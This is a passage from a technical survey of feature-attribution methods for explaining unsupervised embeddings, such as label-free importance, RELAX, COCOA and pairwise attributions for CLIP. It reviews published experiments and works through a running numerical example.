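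Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this with 120 disentangled autoencoders on each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and dSprites (simple shapes drawn from known factors). They attributed each coordinate separately with Gradient SHAP, a randomised variant of integrated gradients, and measured the correlations between the maps of different coordinates. If disentanglement gave each coordinate its own part of the image, these correlations should fall as $\beta$ rises. They fell slightly on MNIST, where the Spearman rank correlation between $\beta$ and the similarity of the maps was −0.15, but rose on dSprites, where it was 0.43.

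The rise makes sense. A shape's position and size are different factors, but a network can compute both from the shape's edges, so two coordinates with clear and distinct meanings can have nearly the same heat map. The test therefore shows only that the heat maps don't reveal what the coordinates mean, not that the coordinates are meaningless. Even in the least correlated autoencoders, a coordinate sometimes responded to one digit but not to a similar one.

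Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, got the same result with the original training. When they added a penalty that made each coordinate's attributions smooth across neighbouring pixels, the correlations on MNIST clearly fell as $\beta$ rose. The penalty is a way to build autoencoders with more readable coordinates, but it doesn't help explain an existing encoder.

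### Label-free importance

Crabbé and van der Schaar weight each coordinate by its value at the explicand, just as they weight classes by their probabilities. The target is an inner product:

$$\gamma(u) = \langle f(x), f(u)\rangle = \sum_k f_k(x)\,f_k(u).$$

An embedding can be explained without labels by using the inner product $\langle f(x), f(u) \rangle$ as a scalar target, where $f(x)$ stays fixed while $u$ varies. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* calls the attribution of this target *label-free importance*. The target needs only a small wrapper around the encoder, and any attribution method for scalar targets can then explain it.

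In the running example the embedding of the explicand is $(4, 2, 0)$, so

$$\gamma(u) = 4(3a+b) + 2(3a-b) = 18a + 2b,$$

and integrated gradients from the zero baseline gives $(18, 2)$.

These scores sum to 20, which is the squared length of $(4, 2, 0)$. This is completeness applied to the new target. For integrated gradients,

$$\sum_i \text{attribution}_i = \gamma(x) - \gamma(x') = \|f(x)\|^2 - \langle f(x), f(x')\rangle.$$

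The last term is zero here because the embedding of the baseline is zero. In general, it is constant for a given explicand and baseline but differs between explicands. With SHAP, the average embedding over the data replaces $f(x')$.

The scores also don't depend on how someone rotates the axes. A rotation $T$ preserves inner products, so for every input $u$,

$$\langle Tf(x), Tf(u)\rangle = \langle f(x), f(u)\rangle.$$

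Rotating the embedding does not change the target function, so every attribution method gives the same scores. For the rotated embedding above, the products are $4.24 \times 4.24a$ and $1.41 \times 1.41b$, which again give $(18, 2)$. Reflecting the embedding or swapping its axes leaves the scores unchanged for the same reason.

Crabbé and van der Schaar weight each coordinate by its own value, arguing that coordinates are usually neuron activations. An inactive neuron has the value zero and drops out of the sum, while a strongly active one counts for more. This is reasonable after a ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. But the embedding of their own MNIST autoencoder comes from a linear layer without an activation function, where zero has no special meaning.

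### Shifting and stretching the embedding

The choice of zero matters a great deal. Suppose we add the constant $(0, -10, 0)$ to the outputs of the running example. The embedding of the explicand becomes $(4, -8, 0)$, and the target becomes

$$\gamma(u) = 4(3a+b) - 8(3a-b-10) = -12a + 12b + 80.$$

The scores change from $(18, 2)$ to $(-12, 12)$. Feature $a$ had nine times the score of $b$, and now it appears to work against the embedding with the same strength as $b$ supports it. Yet a later linear layer could absorb the constant in its bias and produce exactly the same outputs as before. (This is an original calculation for the running example, not a published result, and so are the two that follow.)

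Stretching an axis has a similar effect. If we double the second coordinate and halve the matching weights in the later layer, that layer's output stays the same, but the scores become $(36, -4)$ and the score of $b$ changes sign. Label-free importance is therefore invariant to rotations, but not to the other changes that a linear layer can undo.

Using $f(x) - f(x')$ as the weights instead of $f(x)$ removes the effect of shifts, because any constant added to the embedding cancels. In the running example, the scores are $(18, 2)$ with or without the shift. With integrated gradients, the scores sum to $\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2$, the squared distance between the embeddings of the explicand and the baseline. This change makes the choice of baseline even more important, and it does not correct for stretched axes.

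### Tests on trained encoders

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested label-free importance on three encoders. One came from an autoencoder that removes noise from MNIST digits, and its embeddings have only four coordinates. Another came from an autoencoder trained only on normal heartbeats from ECG5000, a set of heartbeat recordings, and they tested it on abnormal ones. For CIFAR-10 they used SimCLR, which trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same photograph.

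In each case they replaced the highest-scoring features with baseline values and measured how far the embedding moved. The baselines were a black image for MNIST, the average normal heartbeat for ECG5000 and a blurred copy of the photograph for CIFAR-10. The embedding moved sharply with the first few replacements and more slowly after that. It moved further than it did when they replaced random features. Integrated gradients did best on all three encoders.

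Measuring the distance that the embedding moves makes the test fairer than measuring the inner product, which is the quantity the method explains. Distance counts movement in every direction, while the inner product changes only with movement along $f(x)$. A feature that moved the embedding perpendicular to $f(x)$ would therefore get a score of zero, even if it moved the embedding a long way. The good results suggest that few features on MNIST and ECG5000 move the embedding only in perpendicular directions.

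The evidence is weaker for CIFAR-10. Pariza and colleagues reran the original code and confirmed the findings for the digits and the heartbeats, but on CIFAR-10, replacing the high-scoring pixels no longer moved the embedding further than replacing random ones. They didn't have the time or computing power to find out why. Scattered blurred pixels may be unlike anything in the encoder's training images, wherever they fall, so that replacing random pixels moves the embedding more than their importance warrants.

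Pariza and colleagues also tried two new datasets. The method passed the test on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, but did no better than random choice on Cora, a network of academic papers linked by citations. They attribute this failure to gradients that saturate because a citation link is either present or absent.

#### Comparing encoders

Crabbé and van der Schaar also used the maps to ask whether encoders trained for different purposes rely on the same pixels. They trained MNIST encoders to reconstruct digits, remove noise, fill in missing parts or classify, and correlated their label-free maps:

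| Encoder | Reconstruction | Denoising | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.39 | | |
| Inpainting | 0.31 | 0.32 | |
| Classification | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

They compare these figures to how closely two people's eye movements agree when they look at the same picture, and conclude that the encoders aren't interchangeable. The classifier's maps differed from the others no more than the others differed from one another. Pariza and colleagues obtained almost the same range, 0.32 to 0.44.

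The numbers are solid, but we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the task, because the comparison includes no correlation for two encoders trained on the *same* task from different random starting points. The shift problem adds to the doubt. In these autoencoders the embedding sits between two linear layers, so a constant can move from one bias to the other without affecting the reconstruction. Two encoders could therefore arrange the digits identically and still have different maps because their embeddings are centred in different places.

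### Why self-comparison has no gradient

One might prefer a target that shifts can't affect, such as the squared distance to $f(x)$, or one that ignores the embedding's length, such as cosine similarity:

$$\cos(f(u), f(x)) = \frac{\langle f(u), f(x)\rangle}{\|f(u)\|\,\|f(x)\|}.$$

Both have an awkward property, which elementary calculus is enough to prove. (The proof is worked out here and not taken from a paper.) Let the target be

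$$\gamma(u) = s\big(f(u), f(x)\big),$$

where $s(h, f(x))$ compares an embedding $h$ with the explicand's.

1. An input resembles itself as closely as anything can. So $s$ reaches its extremum at $h = f(x)$, a maximum for a similarity and a minimum for a distance.
2. If $s$ is differentiable there, its gradient with respect to $h$ is zero at that point.
3. By the chain rule, the gradient of the target at the explicand is

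$$\nabla\gamma(x) = J^\top\,\nabla_h s\,\big|_{h=f(x)} = J^\top 0 = 0.$$

When the embeddings of $u$ and $x$ are compared by cosine similarity or squared distance, every feature gets a gradient of zero at $u = x$, whatever the network has learned. The gradient is zero because cosine similarity reaches its maximum of 1 there and squared distance reaches its minimum of zero. The inner product of embeddings rescaled to length 1 equals cosine similarity, so its gradient is also zero. Ordinary distance has no gradient at $u = x$ because it comes to a sharp point at zero.

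Saliency, gradient times input and Grad-CAM therefore return blank maps for these targets. In practice the result may be worse, because rounding errors leave tiny nonzero values that rescaling for display can turn into a picture. SmoothGrad doesn't help much, because near a maximum the slopes on opposite sides nearly cancel when averaged. Plain gradients work for similarity targets when the explicand is compared with other examples but not when it is compared with itself, although Lin and colleagues say that they apply to similarity targets without modification. Their experiments use integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and RISE, so the problem doesn't affect their results.

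The unnormalised inner product does have a gradient, because it isn't at a maximum. Doubling the embedding doubles it. But its gradient has a narrow meaning:

$$\nabla_u\langle f(x), f(u)\rangle\big|_{u=x} = J^\top f(x) = \nabla_u\,\tfrac12\|f(u)\|^2\big|_{u=x}.$$

So a label-free saliency map shows which pixels would lengthen or shorten the embedding if changed, but gives no information about its direction. In the running example, half the squared length is $9a^2 + b^2$, whose gradient at the explicand is $(18, 2)$. If the encoder rescales its output to length 1, the map is blank again.

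#### How other methods avoid the problem

Path methods mostly use gradients at inputs other than the explicand, where the similarity isn't at its maximum. Take the negative squared distance in the running example:

$$\gamma(u) = -\|f(u)-f(x)\|^2 = -18(a-1)^2 - 2(b-1)^2.$$

Its gradient at $a = b = 1$ is zero. At the baseline it is $(36, 4)$, and it shrinks steadily along the path, so integrated gradients gives the average, $(18, 2)$. Label-free importance gives the same scores, but here adding a constant to the embedding does not change them.

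A path doesn't help if the similarity stays at its maximum all the way along it. This happens with cosine similarity in the running example, where the embedding at every point between the zero baseline and the explicand is a multiple of $(4, 2, 0)$. The cosine is undefined at the baseline and 1 everywhere else on the path, and the gradients there are all zero. The same happens in any ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero. A blurred image is a safer baseline for these networks if its embedding points in a different direction from the explicand's.

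Masking methods don't use derivatives, so they can detect a drop even where the slope at the explicand is zero. Removing $a$ from the running example lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.316, and removing $b$ lowers it to 0.949, so occlusion gives about $(0.684, 0.051)$. No occlusion score can be negative for such a target, because no altered input can match the explicand better than it matches itself. Occlusion can therefore identify features whose removal changes the embedding's direction, but not features that are evidence against something.

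### RELAX

RELAX applies the random masks of RISE to cosine similarity. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, cover an image with a random mask $M$, compute the embedding of what remains, and score each pixel by

$$\text{attribution}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x), f(x\odot M)\big)\,M_i\big].$$

A pixel scores highly if the masked image's embedding tends to stay similar to the original's when the mask keeps that pixel. Wickstrøm and colleagues measure this with cosine similarity, partly because many encoders are trained with it and partly because earlier work had found that an embedding's direction captures meaning better than its length does. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid of random on-off values, which they enlarge to the size of the image and blur at the edges.

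Like RISE scores, RELAX scores aren't contributions. Suppose each mask keeps $a$ and $b$ independently with probability one half, and the similarity counts as zero when both are masked. RELAX then gives about $(0.487, 0.329)$, but a third feature with no effect on the embedding would still get 0.283. The score for $b$ should be compared with that baseline, which differs from image to image.

Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per image, and state that this keeps the error of a score below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their formula for the number of masks is

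$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2},$$

where $t$ is the error and $\delta$ the probability of exceeding it. For $t = \delta = 0.01$ it requires about 26,500 masks. With 3,000, it guarantees an error below 0.03. The formula assumes the worst case, so the actual error may well be smaller.

RELAX also reports how much the similarity varies among the masks that keep a pixel. A variant, U-RELAX, sets a pixel's score to zero if this variation exceeds a threshold. For a photograph of two birds, U-RELAX kept the bird in front and dropped the one in the background. RELAX had already shown that a SimCLR encoder gave little weight to the background bird, while a classifier's embedding gave it more.

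To evaluate the maps, Wickstrøm and colleagues measured how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on an object that annotators had marked. On photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, with a SimCLR encoder, RELAX's top pixel lay on an object 68.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a gradient method. They also asked 13 people to pick their preferred map for each of ten images. RELAX and U-RELAX received 108 of the 130 votes.

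Neither result is much evidence of RELAX's accuracy. The gradient method averaged the gradients of all the coordinates, so opposite effects cancelled and the map depended on the choice of axes. Hitting an object is a good sign only if the encoder relies on objects, and an accurate map of an encoder that uses the background should fail this test. People may also have preferred RELAX because its maps are smooth. Wickstrøm and colleagues also ran a test meant to measure faithfulness to the model, and RELAX beat the gradient methods there too, but they scored it with AlexNet, a separate classifier, rather than with the encoders they were explaining.

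### Learned masks

Running an encoder 3,000 times per image takes about two seconds on a fast graphics card, which is too slow for video. Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, train a second network to predict the mask directly. The encoder stays fixed. The masking network reads the encoder's intermediate layers and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which gives the mask $m$. Training minimises

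$$-\lambda_1\cos\big(f(x), f(m\odot x)\big) + \lambda_2\|m\|_1 + B.$$

The first term rewards masks that preserve the embedding, and the second charges for every pixel kept. The term $B$ should push the mask towards plain yes-or-no values by penalising it when the kept part and the removed part have similar embeddings. (As printed, with negative cosine similarity as the distance, $B$ has the opposite sign and rewards such similarity, which may be a misprint.)

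The comparison with RELAX and with label-free versions of gradient methods used two measures. Relevance rank counts how many of the top-scoring pixels fall inside the boxes that annotators drew around objects. Relevance mass is the share of the total positive score inside those boxes. These are the results for a SimCLR encoder on Pascal VOC and on COCO, a collection with smaller objects:

| Method | Seconds per image | Rank, VOC | Rank, COCO | Mass, VOC | Mass, COCO |
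|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 2.048 | 0.709 | 0.665 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| NEM-U | 0.002 | 0.692 | 0.562 | 0.710 | 0.656 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.072 | 0.530 | 0.479 | 0.536 | 0.483 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.011 | 0.528 | 0.478 | 0.535 | 0.483 |
| Saliency | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.460 | 0.505 | 0.459 |

The times are averages over several encoders. NEM-U is about a thousand times faster than RELAX and puts more of its score inside the boxes, but it ranks pixels less well. Møller and colleagues say NEM-U's output is best read as an unordered set of pixels. They included both measures because relevance rank favours methods that order the pixels, while relevance mass favours methods that select a set.

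NEM-U has to be trained before it can produce explanations quickly, so it saves time only for someone who needs many of them. Training took ten passes over 2,501 images for VOC and 10,000 for COCO. The masks also depend partly on the training images. The masking network trained on COCO tended to produce denser masks than the one trained on VOC, although both explained the same encoders.

### Newer work on rankings and uncertainty

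Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a masking network to rank the pixels. They start from the insertion curve, which reverses a deletion test by adding features in order of importance and plotting how close the output gets to the original. For an embedding, the score can be similarity to the explicand, and the area under the curve is then the average similarity over all numbers $k$ of features kept. So their method, Ra-NEM, draws a random $k$ at each training step, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and adjusts the network to raise the similarity.

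A single ranking can be best for every $k$ only if the best set of $k$ features is always contained in the best set of $k+1$. Redundant features can break this condition. For example, one pixel may be the most informative on its own, while two others together are more informative than any pair that includes it. A set chosen for one particular $k$ can then preserve the embedding better than the top $k$ features of a single ranking.

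Møller, Ibragimov and Igel report that their method is more faithful than competing methods on image classifiers. This is expected, since they measure faithfulness by these curves and train the network to maximise the area under one of them. The good results they report on other measures are more informative.

Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, object that the variation RELAX reports in a pixel's score doesn't show how certain it is that the pixel is important, which is what most users want to know. Suppose a pixel counts as important if its score exceeds 2. A score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is less precise than 5.6 ± 0.1, but the pixel is clearly important in both cases. REPEAT therefore runs RELAX ten times, classifies each pixel as important or not in each run, and reports how consistent the classifications are.

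They tested the uncertainty maps on trained and randomly initialised encoders, expecting the random ones to give more disordered maps. A positive score means that the random encoder's maps were more disordered. For a ResNet50 on Pascal VOC, REPEAT scored 0.48, RELAX −0.08 and label-free integrated gradients −0.17. The test compares only the uncertainty estimates, not how well each method finds the right pixels.

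Published comparisons of the attributions themselves need to be read with some care, because "label-free" can refer to different targets. Crabbé and van der Schaar defined the label-free target as an inner product, but the "label-free" rows in Lin and colleagues' main results use cosine similarity. Lin and colleagues object that similarity to the explicand may mean little to a person.

Attribution maps can also be compared with those of a supervised model. *MEDALLION* (2026) does this for t-SNE, which places data points in a low-dimensional space without using labels. It compares pixel importances for small images of digits with those from two classifiers trained on the digit labels, a random forest with 96.88% accuracy and a neural network with 98.96%. Agreement shows that the embedding depends on pixels that help to tell digits apart. But an embedding may legitimately depend on other features,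 such as stroke slant or thickness, and a correct attribution would then disagree with both classifiers.

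## Explaining similarity to chosen examples and between two inputs

Label-free importance and RELAX show which features keep the explicand's embedding where it is. People looking at a photograph of a dog are more likely to ask why the encoder treats it like other dogs, or what in it resembles a cat, than what keeps it similar to itself. Lin and colleagues make this objection. They also object that both methods credit a feature for keeping the embedding from moving in any direction, including directions that lead only to the embeddings of noise. In their photograph of a mountain under clouds, the label-free map gave both the mountain and the clouds a mix of high and low scores, so a viewer couldn't tell which mattered more.

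The objection is weaker for researchers who want to compare whole encoders. For most other purposes, it helps to let users choose what to compare the explicand with.

### Similarity to a corpus

Lin and colleagues ask the user for a *corpus* $C$, a set of reference examples such as photographs of dogs, and a foil $F$, which is here a set of contrasting examples and not a class or a word. Their target, *contrastive corpus similarity*, is the mean cosine similarity to the corpus minus the mean cosine similarity to the foil:

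$$\gamma(u) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(f(u),f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v\in F}\cos\big(f(u),f(v)\big).$$

Any attribution method for scalar targets can then explain $\gamma$. They call the result COCOA, for contrastive corpus attribution.

However many examples the two sets contain, the target depends on a single direction in the embedding space. To see this, write $\hat f(u)$ for the embedding rescaled to length 1. Cosine similarity is then the inner product $\langle\hat f(u),\hat f(c)\rangle$. Inner products are linear, so the average of the products equals the product with the average:

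$$\gamma(u) = \langle \hat f(u),\, q\rangle, \qquad q = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\hat f(c) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v\in F}\hat f(v).$$

The vector $q$ points from the foil's average towards the corpus's average and doesn't depend on $u$. The target is therefore the projection of $\hat f(u)$ on $q$, multiplied by the length of $q$. A feature scores highly if it turns the embedding towards $q$.

In the running example, we can use the logits as the embedding, with $(1, 0)$ as the corpus and $(0, 1)$ as the foil. Their embeddings are $(3, 3, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$, so $q$ is $(0, 1.414, 0)$. At the explicand $(1, 1)$, the target is 0.632. Removing $a$ lowers it to $-1$ and removing $b$ raises it to 1, so occlusion gives $(1.632, -0.368)$. Feature $a$ makes the explicand resemble the corpus, and $b$ makes it resemble the foil.

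Plain gradients work for this target, unlike for cosine similarity to the explicand itself, because the explicand usually isn't the input that maximises it. Here the gradient is $(0.379, -0.379)$. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline fails because scaling the input of this encoder doesn't change the cosine. The gradient at a fraction $t$ of the way along the path is therefore $1/t$ times as large as at the end, and its integral is infinite. The problem is easy to miss in software because the numerical sums are finite. A sum over 50 evenly spaced points gives about $(1.71, -1.71)$, and a sum over 300 gives $(2.38, -2.38)$. A blurred copy of the explicand is again the safer baseline, and Lin and colleagues use one.

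They also tried a version with plain inner products instead of cosines, in which the foil removes the shift problem of label-free importance. Adding a constant $k$ to every embedding does not change the difference between the two averages, so $\gamma(u)$ changes only by $\langle k, q\rangle$, which is the same for every input. With cosines, the constant still matters because it changes the lengths by which the embeddings are divided.

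### Tests of COCOA

The tests covered a SimCLR encoder on ImageNet, a SimSiam encoder on CIFAR-10 (SimSiam is another way to train encoders without labels) and the last hidden layer of a classifier that separates normal from abnormal X-rays in the MURA collection. Each corpus held 100 images of one class, and the foil was 1,500 random training images. Lin and colleagues started from a blurred explicand, restored its pixels in order of importance, and averaged the probability that a linear classifier on the embedding gave to the corpus's class. They compared four targets, all based on cosine similarity. These are the areas under the insertion curves when the explicand belonged to the corpus's class, where higher is better:

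| Target | ImageNet, integrated gradients | ImageNet, RISE | CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | CIFAR-10, RISE | MURA, integrated gradients | MURA, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicand | 0.362 | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.630 | 0.631 | 0.704 |
| Explicand minus foil | 0.377 | 0.424 | 0.401 | 0.632 | 0.690 | 0.730 |
| Corpus | 0.377 | 0.394 | 0.355 | 0.588 | 0.653 | 0.701 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.422 | 0.456 | 0.386 | 0.663 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
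| Random order | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.624 |

COCOA did worse than similarity to the explicand in only one case, CIFAR-10 with integrated gradients, where it scored 0.386 against 0.403. The 95% confidence intervals just overlap, and COCOA did better on the deletion test for the same combination, with 0.230 against 0.249 (lower is better). It also did better when similarity was measured with inner products, scoring 0.379 against 0.343. Counting deletion tests and a third attribution method, Gradient SHAP, COCOA was best in 17 of 18 comparisons.

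The foil seems to matter more than the corpus. Treating differences of 0.003 or less as ties, a corpus without a foil did no better than similarity to the explicand in four of the six columns above, and it was clearly worse on CIFAR-10. This makes sense if most images in a dataset share a large part of their embedding, since similarity to the corpus then mostly reflects what photographs in general have in common.

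When the explicand belonged to a different class from the corpus, COCOA scored best in all 18 comparisons. For an X-ray of the other class, it scored 0.590 with RISE, against 0.406 for random order and 0.330 for similarity to the explicand. The last score is low because restoring the pixels that keep an abnormal X-ray similar to itself should make it look less normal. Similarity to the corpus alone is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.497. On ImageNet the differences were tiny in absolute terms. The best insertion score for a different class was 0.0017, so even the pixels ranked highest by the best method hardly made one object look like another.

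Scoring by a linear classifier is a more independent test than scoring by contrastive corpus similarity itself, which Lin and colleagues report only as a sanity check. But the two scores are related, especially on MURA. With two classes and a random foil, $q$ points from the average embedding of one class to that of the other, so it defines a simple linear classifier. This may be why COCOA's advantage was largest on MURA.

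They also used the method to find which parts of a photograph still resemble the original after the alterations used in SimCLR's training. The original photograph served as the corpus and an altered copy as the explicand. For a photograph of an English springer, a breed of dog, the map highlighted the face in every altered copy that the classifier still labeled correctly. When they rotated the photograph by 90 degrees, the classifier labeled it a llama and the map highlighted the body instead.

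#### A caption as the corpus

OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The corpus can therefore be a sentence. Lin and colleagues used "This is a photo of a P" as the corpus, with an object's name for P, and either one or 99 similar sentences as the foil. When a photograph contained both a bicycle and a car, the map located whichever one the sentence named. In the mountain photograph, they could pick out either the mountain or the clouds. The evidence is six photographs, with no measured score.

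### How the corpus and foil change the answer

The attribution can change sign when the user changes only the foil. Keep $(1, 0)$ as the corpus and $(1, 1)$ as the explicand:

| Foil | Target at the explicand | Occlusion (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | (0.949, −0.051) |
| (0, 1) | 0.632 | (1.632, −0.368) |
| (0, −1) | 1.265 | (0.265, 0.265) |

With $(0, -1)$ as the foil, $b$ counts in favour of the corpus, because its positive value separates the explicand from the foil. None of the three answers is wrong, but a reader could not interpret a map labelled only "similarity to the corpus".

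$q$ depends only on the averages of the two sets, so the corpus should be a coherent group. Lin and colleagues prove that the target for a corpus of several groups is the average of the groups' targets, weighted by group size. A corpus of 90 dogs and 10 cats gives dogs nine times the weight of cats, and the combined direction may not represent either animal well.

The corpus and foil sets needn't be large. In their experiments, a single corpus example could work well, and results hardly changed beyond 20 examples. Foil sets of 100 to 5,000 images performed about equally. For embeddings without negative coordinates, a standard bound requires about 1,060 foil images to estimate the target at one input to within 0.05 with 99% probability. This guarantee is loose because the average target values in these tests were often below 0.1, so the stable results are more reassuring.

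A method of this kind also can't detect when the comparison is meaningless. If the encoder has learned nothing about the corpus, $q$ still defines a direction and the attribution method still returns a map. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this as a fundamental limitation and suggest first checking whether the embedding contains information about the corpus.

### Distance to a single reference

Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, explain the cosine distance between the explicand and one reference item, which amounts to a corpus of one example without a foil. They cover the explicand with random masks, as in RISE, and measure the distance from each masked image to the reference. In the high-dimensional embeddings they used, these distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so weighting the masks by distance produced nearly uniform maps. They therefore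 keep only the masks with the largest and smallest distances, and subtract the sum of one group from the sum of the other.

Ranking makes the map readable without tuning weights, but it discards the size of the effect. Two references can produce equally vivid maps even if every part of the image strongly affects its similarity to one and no part much affects its similarity to the other. Subtracting the average distance from each weight would also have removed the uniform background while keeping the effect sizes.

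Meijer and Bos compared photographs using a classifier's 1,000 class probabilities as the embedding. When they compared a bee with a fly as the reference, the wings brought the two closer and the stripes pushed them apart. With another bee as the reference, deleting the most bee-like 15% of the pixels raised the distance almost to its maximum, while deleting pixels in random order had little effect until more than half were gone. When the classifier is nearly certain that the reference is a bee, similarity to it depends almost entirely on the probability of "bee", so the test is close to an ordinary explanation of one class. Their tests with CLIP, where the maps were slightly less sharp, are a better guide to embeddings.

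The maps were stable under small amounts of noise. With the random masks held fixed, the average relative change was 0.06 for the bee and fly and 0.04 for the two bees. A test of whether the maps depend on the network gave less clear results. Shuffling the weights of the final layer reduced the correlation with the original map to 0.09, as expected, but shuffling one other layer alone left it at 0.92. Meijer and Bos could not explain the second result. They did not test any other method on the same pairs.

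The mask settings also affect the explanation. When a photograph of a car was compared with the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels as bicycle-like if the masks kept 10% of the image or less. With 30% or more, the wheels faded and the map mainly showed the car's body. A wheel may look like part of a bicycle when the rest of the car is hidden, but not when the car is visible, so the two maps describe different comparisons.

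### Scores for pairs of features

So far the reference examples have stayed fixed. In a search engine that matches captions to photographs, the user may want to know which word goes with which part of the picture, but a score for each feature can't show that. Suppose a photograph contains a cat and a dog and the caption mentions both. If the encoders match each word to the right animal, each correct pair might contribute 1 and the other pairs 0. If they match each word to the wrong animal, those contributions might be swapped. In both cases, each word and each animal has a total score of 1, so the heat maps are identical.

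What distinguishes the two cases is the contribution of each pair. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive such contributions for any two differentiable encoders whose outputs are compared by an inner product. Let $g$ encode the first input $x$ and $h$ the second input $y$:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,h_k(y).$$

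The method needs a reference for each input, $x'$ and $y'$. The paper uses a black image and a sequence of padding tokens, which fill the positions in a text encoder's input where there are no words. The derivation then takes three steps.

1. Combine the similarities so that effects of either input alone cancel:

$$s(x,y)-s(x',y)-s(x,y')+s(x',y') = \sum_k \big(g_k(x)-g_k(x')\big)\big(h_k(y)-h_k(y')\big).$$

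Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the four terms on the left.

2. Split each bracket among the features of its input, as integrated gradients does:

$$g_k(x)-g_k(x') = \sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\bar J^{\,g}_{ki}, \qquad \bar J^{\,g}_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The matrix $\bar J^{\,g}$ is the *integrated Jacobian*, the Jacobian averaged over the path. The second encoder has its own, $\bar J^{\,h}$.

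3. Substitute both into the first equation. The contribution of feature $i$ of $x$ together with feature $j$ of $y$ is

$$A_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)\Big(\sum_k \bar J^{\,g}_{ki}\,\bar J^{\,h}_{kj}\Big)(y_j-y'_j).$$

Moeller and colleagues derive the same matrix from a double integral of the mixed second derivative of $s$. This integral separates into two single integrals because neither embedding depends on the other input, so the derivation would fail for a model that processes the image and the caption together.

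In the running example, let the logits be the output of both encoders, with inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and zero references. The embeddings are $(4, 2, 0)$ and $(2, 4, 0)$, so the similarity is $8 + 8 = 16$. The Jacobian is constant, and multiplying its transpose by itself gives

$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix}18 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}18 & 0\\ 0 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pair of first features contributes 18 because both inputs have $a = 1$. The pair of second features contributes −2 because the values of $b$ have opposite signs. The mixed pairs contribute nothing, since the columns of the Jacobian for $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular.

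#### The reference terms

The entries of $A$ sum exactly to the four-term combination, which equals the similarity only if the three terms containing a reference add up to zero, as they do here. Moeller and colleagues assume that each of these three terms is close to zero because the references carry no information. That is a substantial assumption for CLIP, which compares embeddings by cosine. CLIP rescales the embedding of a black image to length 1 like any other, so that embedding would have to be nearly perpendicular to the caption's embedding for their similarity to be close to zero.

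In the running example, adding $(0, -10, 0)$ to all embeddings changes the similarity from 16 to 56, but the matrix still contains 18 and −2. The other 40 comes from the reference terms, $60 + 80 - 100$. Shifting all embeddings by the same vector doesn't change the matrix, which is an advantage, but the matrix may explain only part of the similarity that the user sees.

Summing row $i$ of the pair matrix over all features of $y$ gives the integrated gradients score of feature $i$ for the target $\langle g(u), h(y)-h(y')\rangle$. If the encoders rescale their outputs to length 1, this is the COCOA score of feature $i$ with $y$ as the corpus and $y'$ as the foil. The pair matrix shows how each of these scores splits among the features of $y$.

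#### The cost, and tests on CLIP

Computing $\bar J^{\,g}$ requires integrated gradients for every coordinate of the embedding. With 512 coordinates and 50 points on the path, that is 25,600 backward passes for each input. Moeller and colleagues start from the second-last hidden layer of each encoder instead of the pixels and words, so that each pass covers only a small part of the network. They then add up the internal coordinates to get one number for each pair of a word and an image patch. By that layer, however, the vector at each position contains information from other positions, so a patch's score can also reflect pixels outside the patch.

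One test of the scores took an object's name in a caption and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object. On COCO, with OpenAI's CLIP, the patch was inside the box in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the best of four other pairwise methods. Removing patches in order of their scores also lowered the similarity faster than removing them in the order given by the other methods. For words, a pairwise version of LIME did slightly better in some of the tests.

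The scores were positive for the object's own box in 97.1% of cases and negative for the box of another object in the same picture in 65.6%. Moeller and colleagues conclude that mismatches lower the similarity CLIP computes. When they also replaced an object in 100 captions with a plausible wrong one, the score between the replaced word and the original object's box fell in 95.2% of cases.

About half of the clear failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. The attributions may still be accurate in these cases. A model that has learned that rackets appear with tennis courts may use the court to match the word "racket", and an accurate map should then extend beyond the box.

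### The same decomposition with relevance propagation

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, had earlier split the similarity between two inputs of the same encoder into pairs. Their method, BiLRP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation for each coordinate of the embedding and multiplies the results:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k \text{LRP}_i(f_k, x)\;\text{LRP}_j(f_k, y).$$

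*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes both approaches as products of two Jacobian-like matrices, one computed by averaging over a path and the other by propagation rules. BiLRP needs two passes per coordinate, while path averaging needs two per coordinate at every point on the path. Eberle and colleagues reduced the number of passes further by randomly projecting a large embedding onto 100 dimensions.

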